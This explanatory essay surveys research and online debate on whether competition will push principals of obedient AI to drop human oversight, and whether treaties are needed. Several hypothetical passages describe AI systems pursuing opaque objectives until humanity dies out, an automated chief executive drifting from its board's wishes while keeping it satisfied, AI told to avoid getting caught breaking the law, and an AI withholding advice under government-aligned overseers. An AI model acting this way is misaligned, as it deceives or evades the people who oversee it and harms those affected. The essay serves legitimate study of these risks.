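# Competition, Obedient AI and the Case for Binding Rules on Human Oversight

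## What obedient AI, delegation and human oversight mean

Firms and governments now let artificial intelligence make some decisions that people used to make. Much of the research on the dangers of this concerns AI that fails to do what its owners want. A smaller body of work assumes that the AI does what its owners want, and studies the competition between those owners. Each owner may hand over decisions it would rather keep, because an owner that waits for a human to decide falls behind. Some researchers conclude that only an international treaty could prevent this. Others doubt that it would do much harm, or think that ordinary law and markets can deal with it.

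Suppose a company's board has put an AI system in charge of daily management, and the system does what the directors want. For large decisions, such as choosing a new supplier or closing a plant, it sends them a proposal and waits for approval. The directors usually need a few days, because they have other jobs and they ask questions. Then two competitors stop requiring approval. Their systems sign contracts within the hour, and the company starts to lose deals that its directors are still discussing. The directors liked having the last word, but they tell the system to act without their approval, and it does. The competitors' boards may well have been just as reluctant to give up the final say.

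The board in this case is the *principal*, the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. The system is *obedient AI*, meaning that it does what its principal intends. Many authors call such a system "aligned" or "intent-aligned", but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also applies the word to whole economies and states that give people roughly what they want. A board can have a perfectly obedient manager in an economy that is becoming less aligned in this wider sense. An obedient system also need not serve anyone other than its principal. If it obeys a mining company, what it does for the village downstream depends on the company's wishes and on the law.

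Assuming that AI systems are obedient sets aside what economists call the principal-agent problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes this as a situation in which whoever takes on a task has different motives from whoever hands it over. Real systems do not fully meet the assumption, but it helps isolate one cause of people losing their place in decisions. If that happens even when every system obeys, better techniques for making AI obey will not restore their place.

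*Delegation* means letting an AI system make a decision and act on it without a human approving that decision. A company's board delegates if it lets the system sign a contract, but not if the system only drafts the contract and a director reads and signs it. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, stress that delegation hands over authority and responsibility along with the work, and they want stricter controls where nobody can undo the result, as with a financial trade or a deleted database.

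*Human oversight* is a person's power to understand, approve, change or stop what an AI system does. With a human *in the loop*, every action needs a person's approval, so no contract goes out until a director signs it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, the system might place orders all day while a purchasing officer monitors them and can cancel any of them. With humans *out of the loop*, nobody approves or watches what the system does, and the directors might learn about its contracts from the quarterly accounts.

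A person in the loop may still control very little. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes two hostile countries, each with a system to detect attacks by the other. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In another, people monitor the output and have public orders to retaliate if it shows an attack. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. The stricter term *meaningful human control* is therefore used for oversight in which the person has the information, time, skill and authority to decide otherwise.

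The *oversight cost* is the speed, money or quality that a principal gives up by keeping a human in a decision. For the board it was a few days per contract. It can also include wages, because one person can follow only so many systems. A firm that runs thousands of agents has to hire many overseers or let most decisions through unread. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle, and they treat the equivalent number for AI agents as not yet established.

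### Hockey helmets

The directors face a *collective action problem*, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than another they could reach together. Schelling (1973) gave a well-known example from ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with a *Newsweek* story about Teddy Green, a Boston player injured by a stick to the head. Players at the time mostly skated without helmets. Many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull also blamed vanity. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

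A column in the Taipei Times (2005) explains that a hockey player without a helmet perhaps sees and hears a little better, so he accepts a higher risk of injury to improve his team's chances. When the other team does the same, the chances return to where they were, and every player carries the extra risk. In the interview *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), Schelling sums up the problem by saying that everyone might wish for someone to compel them to do what they would not do individually.

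According to the column, players voting in secret ballots almost always favour a helmet rule. Schelling's article reports no ballot, only the remark in *Newsweek*. The National Hockey League began requiring helmets in 1979, and Gray, in *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*, recalls that helmets met with resistance. The argument still holds if some players did not want the rule, but it requires most of them to prefer a league with helmets to one without, and people disagree about the equivalent choice for AI.

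The board's approval procedure is like the helmet in that each director can sincerely want it and still vote to drop it. The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, a player who goes without a helmet gains only a relative advantage, which disappears once his opponents copy him, but a company that decides faster may also make cheaper or better products, and that gain remains when its competitors do the same. The Taipei Times column emphasizes this difference, arguing that individual choice works remarkably well when rewards depend on absolute performance and goes wrong when they depend on rank. Second, spectators can see whether a player wears a helmet, but a rival cannot see whether a director reads a proposal before approving it. Schelling noted that enforcement usually depends on whether anyone can monitor individual choices. In agreements between states, the means of checking that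 other parties comply is called *verification*.

Collective action problems also differ in how hard they are to fix. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In an *assurance game*, each side prefers to cooperate if it can trust the other to do so. Schelling concluded that talking may be enough to reach the better outcome if that outcome sustains itself once people confidently expect it. If each party would still be tempted to defect, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the parties need coercion, an enforceable contract or some other way to make each one's choice depend on everyone else's.

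### Rules, and races to loosen them

No authority can discipline sovereign states the way a hockey league can bench a player who turns up without a helmet, so the source of a rule matters. A *voluntary commitment* is a promise that a firm or state can withdraw when it likes, such as a company's published policy that a person will make all final hiring decisions. National law binds the firms under it, but the government that passed it can weaken it without other states' agreement. For the treaty argument, a *binding rule* is an obligation under international law that a state has accepted by treaty, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States sometimes break or leave treaties, but the other parties then have a recognised complaint and may have agreed in advance on inspections or penalties.

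Rules at that level are meant to prevent a *regulatory race to the bottom*, in which states weaken their rules or enforcement because other states' rules are weaker. In one of Critch's scenarios, such a race begins after governments demand more detailed reports from highly automated companies. Some countries loosen their policies to attract those companies and boom, and the stricter countries either loosen theirs too or decline in importance. The scenario is hypothetical, and Critch himself points to policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle.

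### Three claims

The argument for a treaty consists of three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

- **Claim A:** competition pushes the principals of obedient AI to remove humans from decisions.
- **Claim B:** those principals end up worse off than if all of them had kept humans in.
- **Claim C:** only binding international rules can prevent this.

Claim A is that competition forces people out of decisions, so a company that removes them because it likes the result is not an example of it. For A to hold, oversight has to be a disadvantage, rivals have to be able to exploit that disadvantage to win business or a battle, and the loss has to outweigh whatever the principal valued in having a person decide. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this pressure in employment, where companies that might prefer to keep their staff may have to replace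 them with cheaper and more capable AI because other firms have automated further. But the value of the information that a human gathers can limit the pressure. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), if that information is valuable enough, an organisation may do best to leave authority with the human even where the AI predicts better. Assuming that AI is obedient probably strengthens A on balance, since a board that trusts its system has one less reason to watch it.

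Even if A is true, B may be false. For example, commercial pressure removed the operators from lifts, and few landlords would vote for a rule to bring them back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes this idea further, offering a framework in which humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On that view, a board that no longer approves contracts may have lost nothing it wanted, provided the company still goes in the direction the board wants. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which analyses failures of coordination over AI, acknowledges that some people think the benefits of rapid deployment exceed the costs of failing to coordinate, and so deny that the competitive outcome is worse for everyone.

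B also depends on whose losses count. As worded, it concerns principals. Schelling warned that organising a disciplined choice is the participants' problem and "not necessarily ours", and his examples included conspirators setting up a monopoly. If every firm in an industry agreed to decide slowly, the firms might be happier and their customers worse off. Delegation can also harm outsiders. Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about citizens and workers, many of whom are nobody's principal and would have no say in whether a board delegates. A treaty might be worth having for their sake even if B as worded were false, but that argument would rest on harm to outsiders rather than to principals.

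B can be true while C is false. Hockey players, for example, had a real collective action problem, and a league solved it. If most of the competing firms are in one country, its legislature can do what the league did. If the situation is an assurance game, a credible joint announcement might be enough. Schelling asked how many parties must hold back before those who do are better off than if nobody had, even if the rest carry on as before. If a few large economies are enough, a worldwide agreement would be unnecessary. *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists international agreements as one of several proposed remedies for racing, along with schemes under which AI developers promise in advance to share exceptional profits, and proof that advanced AI endangers even the winner.

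C also has support. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a 2024 comparative analysis that found national and subnational approaches to AI insufficient because of races to the bottom. The analysis found only one kind of historical precedent for governing powerful dual-use technologies internationally, a non-proliferation regime combined with norms on use, and found serious difficulties in applying even that to AI. This supports "international" in C better than "binding", since states can follow norms on use without a treaty.

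### Where the idea came from, and who holds what

The pattern is older than its application to obedient AI. In his post of 31 March 2021, Critch credits earlier work, including Stuart Armstrong's on companies that cut safety standards to keep up, and the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander's "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe supplied the term "structural risk" for danger that arises from the relationship between parties, such as deep distrust between two armed states. The automated companies in Critch's post push humans out regardless of which firm or system takes each step, but they also pursue opaque objectives of their own, so they are not a pure example of obedient AI. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues extended the reasoning from the economy to culture and the state,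 and argued that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

People take three positions on claims A, B and C. Supporters of binding rules accept all three, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a military version of their case, in which each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Those who think obedient AI leaves people in control mainly reject B, arguing that a principal that dislikes where things are heading can tell its systems to change course or make a deal with its rivals. Those who rely on national law, market discipline and voluntary commitments can accept A and much of B, but disagree with the treaty's supporters about C.

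## The case that only binding rules can keep humans in decisions

Most of the argument for a treaty comes from people who did not propose one. They gave reasons to think that a company or state that competes with others cannot voluntarily keep humans in its decisions. The conclusion that only binding international rules would be enough requires several further steps, some of which have much less support.

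### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines that several technology companies develop software that analyses a firm's cash flows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff and find that it can also settle conflicts between employees. Companies that leave most decisions to people begin to fall behind. Firms in nearly every industry adopt the software, and some replace their chief executives with it.

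The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they do more and more of their business with each other. Firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities form a small economy, which Critch calls the *production web*. Its robots can build almost anything, so it eventually needs nothing from outside companies, and most of its human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Banks with human staff are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members worry, but can no longer tell whether their companies serve people. The courts offer no remedy because antitrust law is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on those companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies go on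 to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells four versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate and keep the companies' business. In the last, organisations that exist only as software reach the same point in a year or two. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to reach the same result whichever party takes each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. He therefore expects that correcting or closing one AI system or company would not be enough to stop the production web.

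The four versions are weak evidence, since one author wrote them all and made competition decisive in each, but they are useful because they spell out a mechanism that others can challenge. One obvious objection is that a company whose AI obeys its shareholders would have no reason to use up their oxygen. The companies in the story do so partly because training has left their software with opaque objectives of its own. Critch addressed this in the discussion under the post, where he described a company whose AI follows orders.

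### The automated chief executive

The company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the system's course. Eventually the directors find these meetings slow and bureaucratic and see the company becoming uncompetitive, so they tell the system to consult them less often. Even if it warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. "All Boards wish other Boards would stop doing this", Critch writes, but neither the boards nor their AI systems reach a deal. He mentions antitrust law as one obstacle, presumably because it restricts agreements between competitors.

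This is a better example of the problem than the production web, because the system follows its instructions throughout, including the instruction to consult the board less. The directors end up with many trade-offs they would rather not have made. Training the system to be more obedient would not bring the check-ins back, because the board cancelled them. Critch would prefer the competing boards to strike a bargain, and in 2021 he thought that researchers who wanted to reduce the danger should work on how companies and countries could reach one.

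The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system which lets its principals drift towards disaster is not obedient in any useful sense. Carl Shulman, another participant, replied that governments with honest AI advisers would step in. Christiano also asked what advantage anyone would gain by ignoring human values. Critch answered with a story about two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve those values. Within A, a group emerges that puts business efficiency first. The change is too gradual for the leaders of A and B to meet about it. The group's companies make A more productive, until A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power over the group, and B lets a similar group grow to keep up. Critch argues that these advantages add up, even though each may be small.

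The story explains how two states could fail to make a deal that both would want. It also poses a problem for anyone who hopes for a treaty, because leaders who do not notice the shift while they can still reverse it will not negotiate a treaty about it in time either. The supporters' case therefore depends on somebody recognising the danger early and persuading governments to act before they feel it.

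In the same 2021 discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century of a race to the bottom on control, in which two or more cultures gradually loosen their hold on their technology until humanity goes extinct. He gave at most about a 3% chance of a single system taking over the world. He said both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. These are one researcher's estimates, and he has since become more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote a figure of 50% that he gave in 2024.

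### Why firms and states would stop needing people

Critch assumes in his stories that companies and governments serve people to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they do so largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Besides voting and choosing what to buy, people can withhold their work, and institutions have had to take that into account. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Once AI can do the work, institutions no longer have this reason to treat people well.

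The paper lists four incentives for firms to replace people. The first is competitive pressure, since a company that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to companies that let AI decide on investments and supplies. The second is that AI scales more easily, because a firm can copy a system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Third, regulators adapt more slowly than the technology spreads, which leaves gaps in the rules. Fourth, people who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, so companies later have fewer skilled people to hire.

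Of these, only competitive pressure depends directly on what rivals do. Even a monopoly would want cheap copies of its best employees. If firms delegated decisions to AI for that reason, that delegation would not support Claim A, and a treaty against it would have to override the firms' wishes instead of helping them do what they already preferred.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, states have three incentives: competition with other states, cheaper and better administration, and more control over their own populations. Here, too, only the first is a race. The wish for control raises a different problem, because obedience itself can be harmful. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd risks their refusal, whereas an obedient AI system would presumably carry out the order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether military AI could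 leave room for this kind of human disobedience.

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that decision-makers who resist these pressures will eventually lose their place to those who do not. If so, decision-makers have more than an incentive to give in; they are almost compelled to. The claim is plausible for a company with thin margins and many competitors, but less obviously true for a large state or a company with loyal customers, which might bear the cost of oversight for decades. Much depends on how long "eventually" is, and the paper does not estimate it.

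Much of the paper explains why the state may not protect people from the economy, and why public opinion may not restrain the state. Companies that earn money without workers can spend it on lobbying and on shaping the news. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Meanwhile, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and more people turn to it for company, which may make it harder for them to organise. Each institution becomes less able to correct the others as the others get worse. If voters got the state to take over the automated companies, the state would be richer and need them even less. There may also be little protest. In a scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people do not revolt because automation at first makes food and houses cheaper, and because resistance seems pointless.

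For the same reasons, Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. A system that lobbies for a mining company or collects taxes for the treasury can serve its institution faithfully without making it care about people it no longer needs. The reasoning is careful, but it concerns a future economy. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, appeared as a position paper, a format for arguments about what the field should take seriously.

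The paper first proposes measuring how much influence people still have. It then proposes direct limits on AI, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's autonomy in some areas, preventing it from owning assets and taxing the revenue it generates. These limits are the proposals closest to a rule on delegation. The paper says that their success depends on international coordination, but it does not spell out a treaty. It also calls them mostly "stopgaps", which suggests that a binding rule would mainly buy time. For a lasting solution, it proposes stronger democratic processes, AI delegates that faithfully represent people, and research into how whole societies can stay aligned with human interests.

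### A choice in wartime

The pressure to delegate is probably greatest when competitors could lose more than market share. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes leaders in a hypothetical war who must decide whether to give their AI weapons more autonomy. They estimate a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons if they do, but they are certain to lose the war if they don't and their opponents do. Since countries at war often believe that their existence is at stake, Hendrycks argues that rational leaders may take the risk, even though losing control could kill everyone. He calls this kind of AI arms race a collective action problem, because the opponents face the same choice and both sides end up taking the risk without gaining an advantage.

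Most of Hendrycks's paper argues that competition will favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power, and he recommends research on making AI safe as one defence. Yet more obedient weapons would lower the 10% risk of losing control in his example, while refusing to delegate would still mean certain defeat, so leaders would be more tempted to delegate. Suppose they expect even odds of winning if they delegate and keep control. At a 10% risk, they should delegate unless they consider losing control more than about five times as bad as defeat. At a 1% risk, the threshold rises to about fifty times. Even perfectly obedient weapons would carry some risk, because a faulty sensor could mislead them or two automated forces could escalate faster than anyone could intervene.

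The example leaves out what the leaders would do if their opponents held back. If they would then prefer to avoid the 10% risk, the two sides are in an assurance game, and credible information about each other's weapons might be enough to keep humans in control. If they would delegate anyway in order to win, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma and need some form of enforcement. More obedient weapons make the second case more likely, because a leader who trusts them gives up more by holding back. This may be the strongest reason to think that better-behaved AI would increase the need for binding rules.

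Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation, and he cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that rival states can agree to limit a danger. He ends by urging companies and nations to engage in "unprecedented multi-lateral cooperation to extinguish competitive pressures". That goes further than a rule about who approves a decision, because it aims to end the competition itself. Arms treaties are only a partial precedent, because most of their limits concern things an inspector can count or test for, whereas letting a weapon choose its own targets changes how an army uses what it already has.

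### From competition to a treaty

Even if all of this is right, a supporter of Claim C still has to show that easier remedies would fail. Those remedies are restraint by a single company or state, national law, voluntary promises, and non-binding international cooperation.

The case against relying on individual restraint is the most developed. In Critch's stories, companies that keep human managers fall behind, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of firms and governments. Hendrycks adds that companies will gradually stop checking their systems' output after months or years in which it needed no correction. He also expects companies that tell their AI not to get caught breaking the law to gain an advantage over competitors that tell it not to break the law at all. However, none of these authors measures how much of a disadvantage human oversight would be. Companies can survive small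 disadvantages for a long time, and Christiano thinks this one would be tiny.

For national law, the argument rests mostly on scenarios. Critch has countries loosen their reporting rules to attract automated companies, and in *The AI Risk Spectrum* governments must choose between keeping human oversight and keeping the automated economy. Expert opinion adds some support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 specialists, reports that they put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from governance failure at 14 to 17% if things carry on as they are. It notes that most current legislation applies within countries, while competition extends beyond them. But it concludes only that some risks may require international coordination and that domestic regulation might deal with others. Claim C follows from this only if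 a company can escape a country's oversight rules and still compete with the firms that follow them.

The claim that voluntary promises lapse under pressure is mostly an assumption. The reasoning is that a promise to keep humans in decisions is hardest to keep when a competitor has just broken a similar one, and whoever made it is free to withdraw it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that competition tempts developers to press for weaker regulation or to offer self-regulation instead, which may fail. The argument needs a stronger claim than that. In an assurance game, promises can hold for years if each party sees the others keeping theirs. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon is one of the few real cases in which such a promise has come under heavy pressure.

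Some people who accept the diagnosis prefer non-binding forms of international cooperation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that institutions may favour stronger safeguards and still fear losing ground to faster rivals. It suggests shared evaluation methods, technical standards, incident reporting and information exchange, and adds that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere. Supporters of a treaty can answer with the scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where leaders agree to limit automation but the agreements collapse, because any country that cheats captures markets from those that comply. But cheating would be just as profitable under a treaty if nobody could detect or punish it, so the scenario supports verification and penalties, which a binding obligation is one way to get but does not guarantee.

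Other proposals would avoid the choice between a treaty and looser cooperation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* considers merging all development of transformative AI into a single global project, which would remove the competitors altogether. It warns that whoever ran the project might gain permanent and even totalitarian power, which could be worse than the competition the project was meant to end. Supporters of a treaty can reply that binding rules would leave several developers in place to check one another. Sahoo (2026), in the workshop paper *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, accepts that institutions will treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck, but proposes constitutional limits on delegation and deliberately slow decision-making. These limits would bind only the governments that adopted them, and the treaty's supporters fear rival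 states that would not.

Very few authors call for binding rules, and those who do often want to restrict something other than delegation. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, now runs an organisation that campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he has called for "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", led by the United States and China, and has suggested that the most robust method would be to stop producing advanced AI chips. These measures would restrict what AI can do, regardless of who approves its decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues for protecting human authority itself through arms control. It observes that refusing to adopt superior military AI may look irresponsible to those in charge of a country's security,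 and that human oversight becomes impractical as automated operations grow more complex. Its proposal covers only armed forces, so a treaty that also kept people in companies' decisions would need a separate argument.

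## The case that obedient AI leaves people in control

Several researchers accept that competition will push people out of day-to-day decisions but deny that people will lose control as a result. They argue that an owner who stops approving decisions still owns the system and can still tell it what those decisions should achieve. They mainly reject Claim B, that delegation leaves principals worse off than if all of them had kept humans involved in decisions.

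### A firm that obeys its shareholders

Christiano's objection to Critch's production web starts from a fully automated company that can trade as fast as any other firm and whose AI does what its shareholders want. He grants that competition would make the company produce and save a great deal, but argues that competition does not determine how it uses the proceeds. If the shareholders want dividends or clean rivers, the company can spend its money on those. If food or oxygen ran short, AI systems working for people who need them would try as hard to secure them as a factory's system tries to secure steel. Christiano therefore asked Critch to describe the decisions of an obedient AI chief executive as its company stops benefiting people, and why it would not explain the danger to the board.

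Critch answered with the example of the automated chief executive whose board cancels its check-ins, and described alignment as a matter of degree. He argued that it is unsafe to treat a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 remains 1. He expects companies to strike deals easily on simple aims, such as raising production, but to fail on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values, so that the simple aims gradually displace the complicated ones.

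Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he still considered this chief executive misaligned. He wrote that keeping the directors happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned", and is what he would expect if researchers made no progress on alignment.

This dispute is partly about a word, but it also raises a real question about how much a system learns from its check-ins that it could not have worked out alone. Another participant suggested that the two men had different kinds of check-in in mind. If a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, a system that needs it is only slightly misaligned, and a board that skips it because of competition gives up something that takes little effort. If a check-in takes much of the effort that went into training the system, the system was never very obedient.

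If AI systems are obedient, Christiano seems right about drift inside a single firm, because the directors can ask for an honest report at any time and will get one. Critch's remaining point is narrower, that the directors may dislike the report but carry on because their competitors are doing so.

A board may also ask for the wrong thing. One commenter noted that companies aim to maximise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting the people who hold them. Someone who lives next to a smelter and owns shares in it can profit from the shares while being harmed by the pollution. An AI that follows the board's instruction to raise the share price would not correct this.

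### Copying the winning strategy

Christiano had already made a more general argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). He imagines AI systems with their own aims controlling 1% of the world's resources and people controlling the other 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people could then divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group is as good at gaining influence as those systems, each should end up with as much influence as they do, leaving people with 99%.

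The strategy-stealing assumption, whose name comes from game theory, is that for any strategy a rival AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. The influence they gain should be "flexible", like money, so that they can decide later what to do with it. They don't need to spy on anyone, because their own AI looks for a good plan in the same way as the rival AI does, and they receive the gains.

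The same reasoning applies to competing principals, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt relied on it in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. A critic had asked him to imagine two teams of people and AI, where whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while Team B adds that its people must stay in charge. The critic predicted that A would survive, with no people in power. Greenblatt replied that B's people could tell their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible. He argued that this would put B at almost no disadvantage, so B should win nearly half the time if neither team starts ahead. He also asked why only one team could survive.

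Greenblatt's answer works because B's people stop making decisions. They choose the system's purpose and keep the gains, but during the week they neither approve its actions nor follow them. Anyone who defends human control this way accepts most of Claim A and is betting that people can do without the oversight they give up.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, doubted that people could keep up even on these terms. In the discussion under Christiano's post, he argued that an AI system that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that makes its own long-term plans. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman opponent. The player may see that the opponent is taking better positions, but can do nothing about it except let another program choose every move. Christiano answered that the user would give much broader instructions than "Start a car company",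 such as to make money and ensure that the user remains in control of the company and its profits. Wei Dai suspected him of assuming narrow instructions when he argued that the AI was safe, and broad ones when he argued that it was competitive. The suspicion seems fair, since an owner who gives a very broad instruction can hardly check how the system carries it out and has to rely on its obedience.

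Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first is that people cannot build AI that obeys them. The other ten could matter even if people can build obedient AI.

Several problems arise because people are more vulnerable than machines. A ruthless rival could threaten to release a plague or to wreck the ecosystems people need. It could also change what people want, and people might have to cut themselves off from others to prevent that. Some ideologies may be easier to spread, which helps whoever holds them. Values also change between generations, although Christiano worries less about this because later generations may be wiser.

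Other failures favour groups that are reckless or united. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority could not copy that threat. People who care little about destruction can use productive but dangerous technology that cautious people avoid. Groups with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to join forces. People also want things other than future influence. If they spend a tenth of their resources on gaining influence while a rival with 1% spends everything, the rival ends up with roughly a tenth of the influence. Christiano adds, without giving it much weight, that influencing civilisations in computer simulations might matter.

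The last failure is the most relevant here. Institutions can pursue their own agendas, and if large organisations work best when they chase simple measures of success, society may end up serving those measures. Christiano thought in 2019 that institutions were still much weaker than people in the relevant sense. He added that he would worry more about them if AI alignment were not an issue, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. He concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation, and that a majority can often stop a minority instead of copying its strategy. One reviewer thought the post made a better case against the assumption than for it.

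### What it costs to hold back

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how large an advantage a competitor gains by ignoring human values. Christiano gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income while people on average save 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half.

The loss is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. Your wealth then grows 95/99 as fast as everyone else's, so while theirs multiplies by 10,000, yours multiplies by 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900. If you started with 1% of the world's wealth, you would finish with about 0.69%. At 3% growth a year, a 10,000-fold expansion takes more than three centuries. By either estimate, the loss is slow unless AI makes growth much faster.

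The same formula can apply to oversight. If keeping people involved in decisions lowers a principal's growth rate by a fraction *c* relative to its rivals, and the economy grows *G*-fold, the principal's share of the economy is multiplied by *G*^(−*c*).

| Reduction in growth rate due to oversight | Fraction of share left after 100-fold growth | Fraction of share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
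| 1% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A principal that loses 1% of its growth rate to human oversight can keep people in its decisions for a very long time, but one that loses 20% becomes small relative to its competitors. The dispute therefore depends on how much oversight slows growth, which neither Christiano nor Critch measured.

Christiano called the cost of achieving human values "extremely low", but his example is about consumption, as is Greenblatt's estimate that feeding everyone takes about 1% of the world's output. Keeping people fed could be cheap even if waiting for them to decide is expensive. One of Greenblatt's critics compared a company that spends $5,000 a month on one person and $5,000 on five AI workers with a company that spends all $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors would prefer the second. But at those prices, a company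 with one overseer for every thousand AI workers would spend only about 0.5% of its budget on oversight. The cost of delay is harder to bound, because a day's wait costs more as competitors' systems get faster, so *c* may rise over time.

It also matters whether the principal cares about its total wealth or its share of the world's wealth. With 20% slower growth, it would still become nearly 1,600 times richer while its rivals became 10,000 times richer. A family might be delighted with that, but a state that has to defend itself against those rivals would not. Christiano recognised that the harm would come mainly from war or a race for resources in space. He wrote that, if so, people should discuss the agreements and treaties that could prevent those wars. He thought taxes already moved far more wealth from savers to spenders than this kind of competition would move the other way.

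### Honest advisers

Shulman was optimistic for a different reason, that only a few governments would need to act. By his figures in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. Their share of the AI and computing industries was larger still. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers do not blatantly lie, leaders will learn that unrestrained competition would kill them along with everyone else. The powers are few enough to bargain with each other, and rich enough to accept a large cost and still stay ahead of smaller countries. Shulman thought their motive would be more like the motive for avoiding nuclear war than the motive for cutting carbon emissions. He made an exception for a world in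 which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers can stop them.

This puts Shulman closer to the treaty's supporters than he may seem, since a few powers that force a slowdown might well do it through a binding agreement. But he expects leaders to reach one when the danger becomes clear, while the supporters fear it will be too late by then.

Shulman conceded that, even with aligned advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably would not. Another participant described a war that nobody chooses, in which leaders on both sides overestimate how well their AI systems bargain. The systems recommend in good faith automatic threats of retaliation, which are triggered before anyone can intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to systems that were so bad at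 forecasting. The participant answered that leaders might see the systems excel at other tasks and assume they were good at this one too.

Greenblatt expects people to ask AI where different ways of running an organisation would lead, and to avoid any that would make them lose power. Selfishness would be enough to motivate them, without a bargain, because shareholders, directors and officials all want to keep their power. If some organisations went wrong anyway, others could take them to court. He allows that this might not work for problems that require coordination, which are the problems treaties are meant to solve.

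One critic, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked who would be seeking the AI's advice. Chief executives and prime ministers, he argued, often serve the institutions they nominally lead. He imagined a citizen whose AI confirms that people are losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. Because government-aligned overseers are watching it, the AI then declines to advise on destabilising the government and offers mental health tips instead. Another critic said that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes weeks to decide will not survive. Greenblatt replied that people need not make every decision themselves, as long as they ask for advice at some point.

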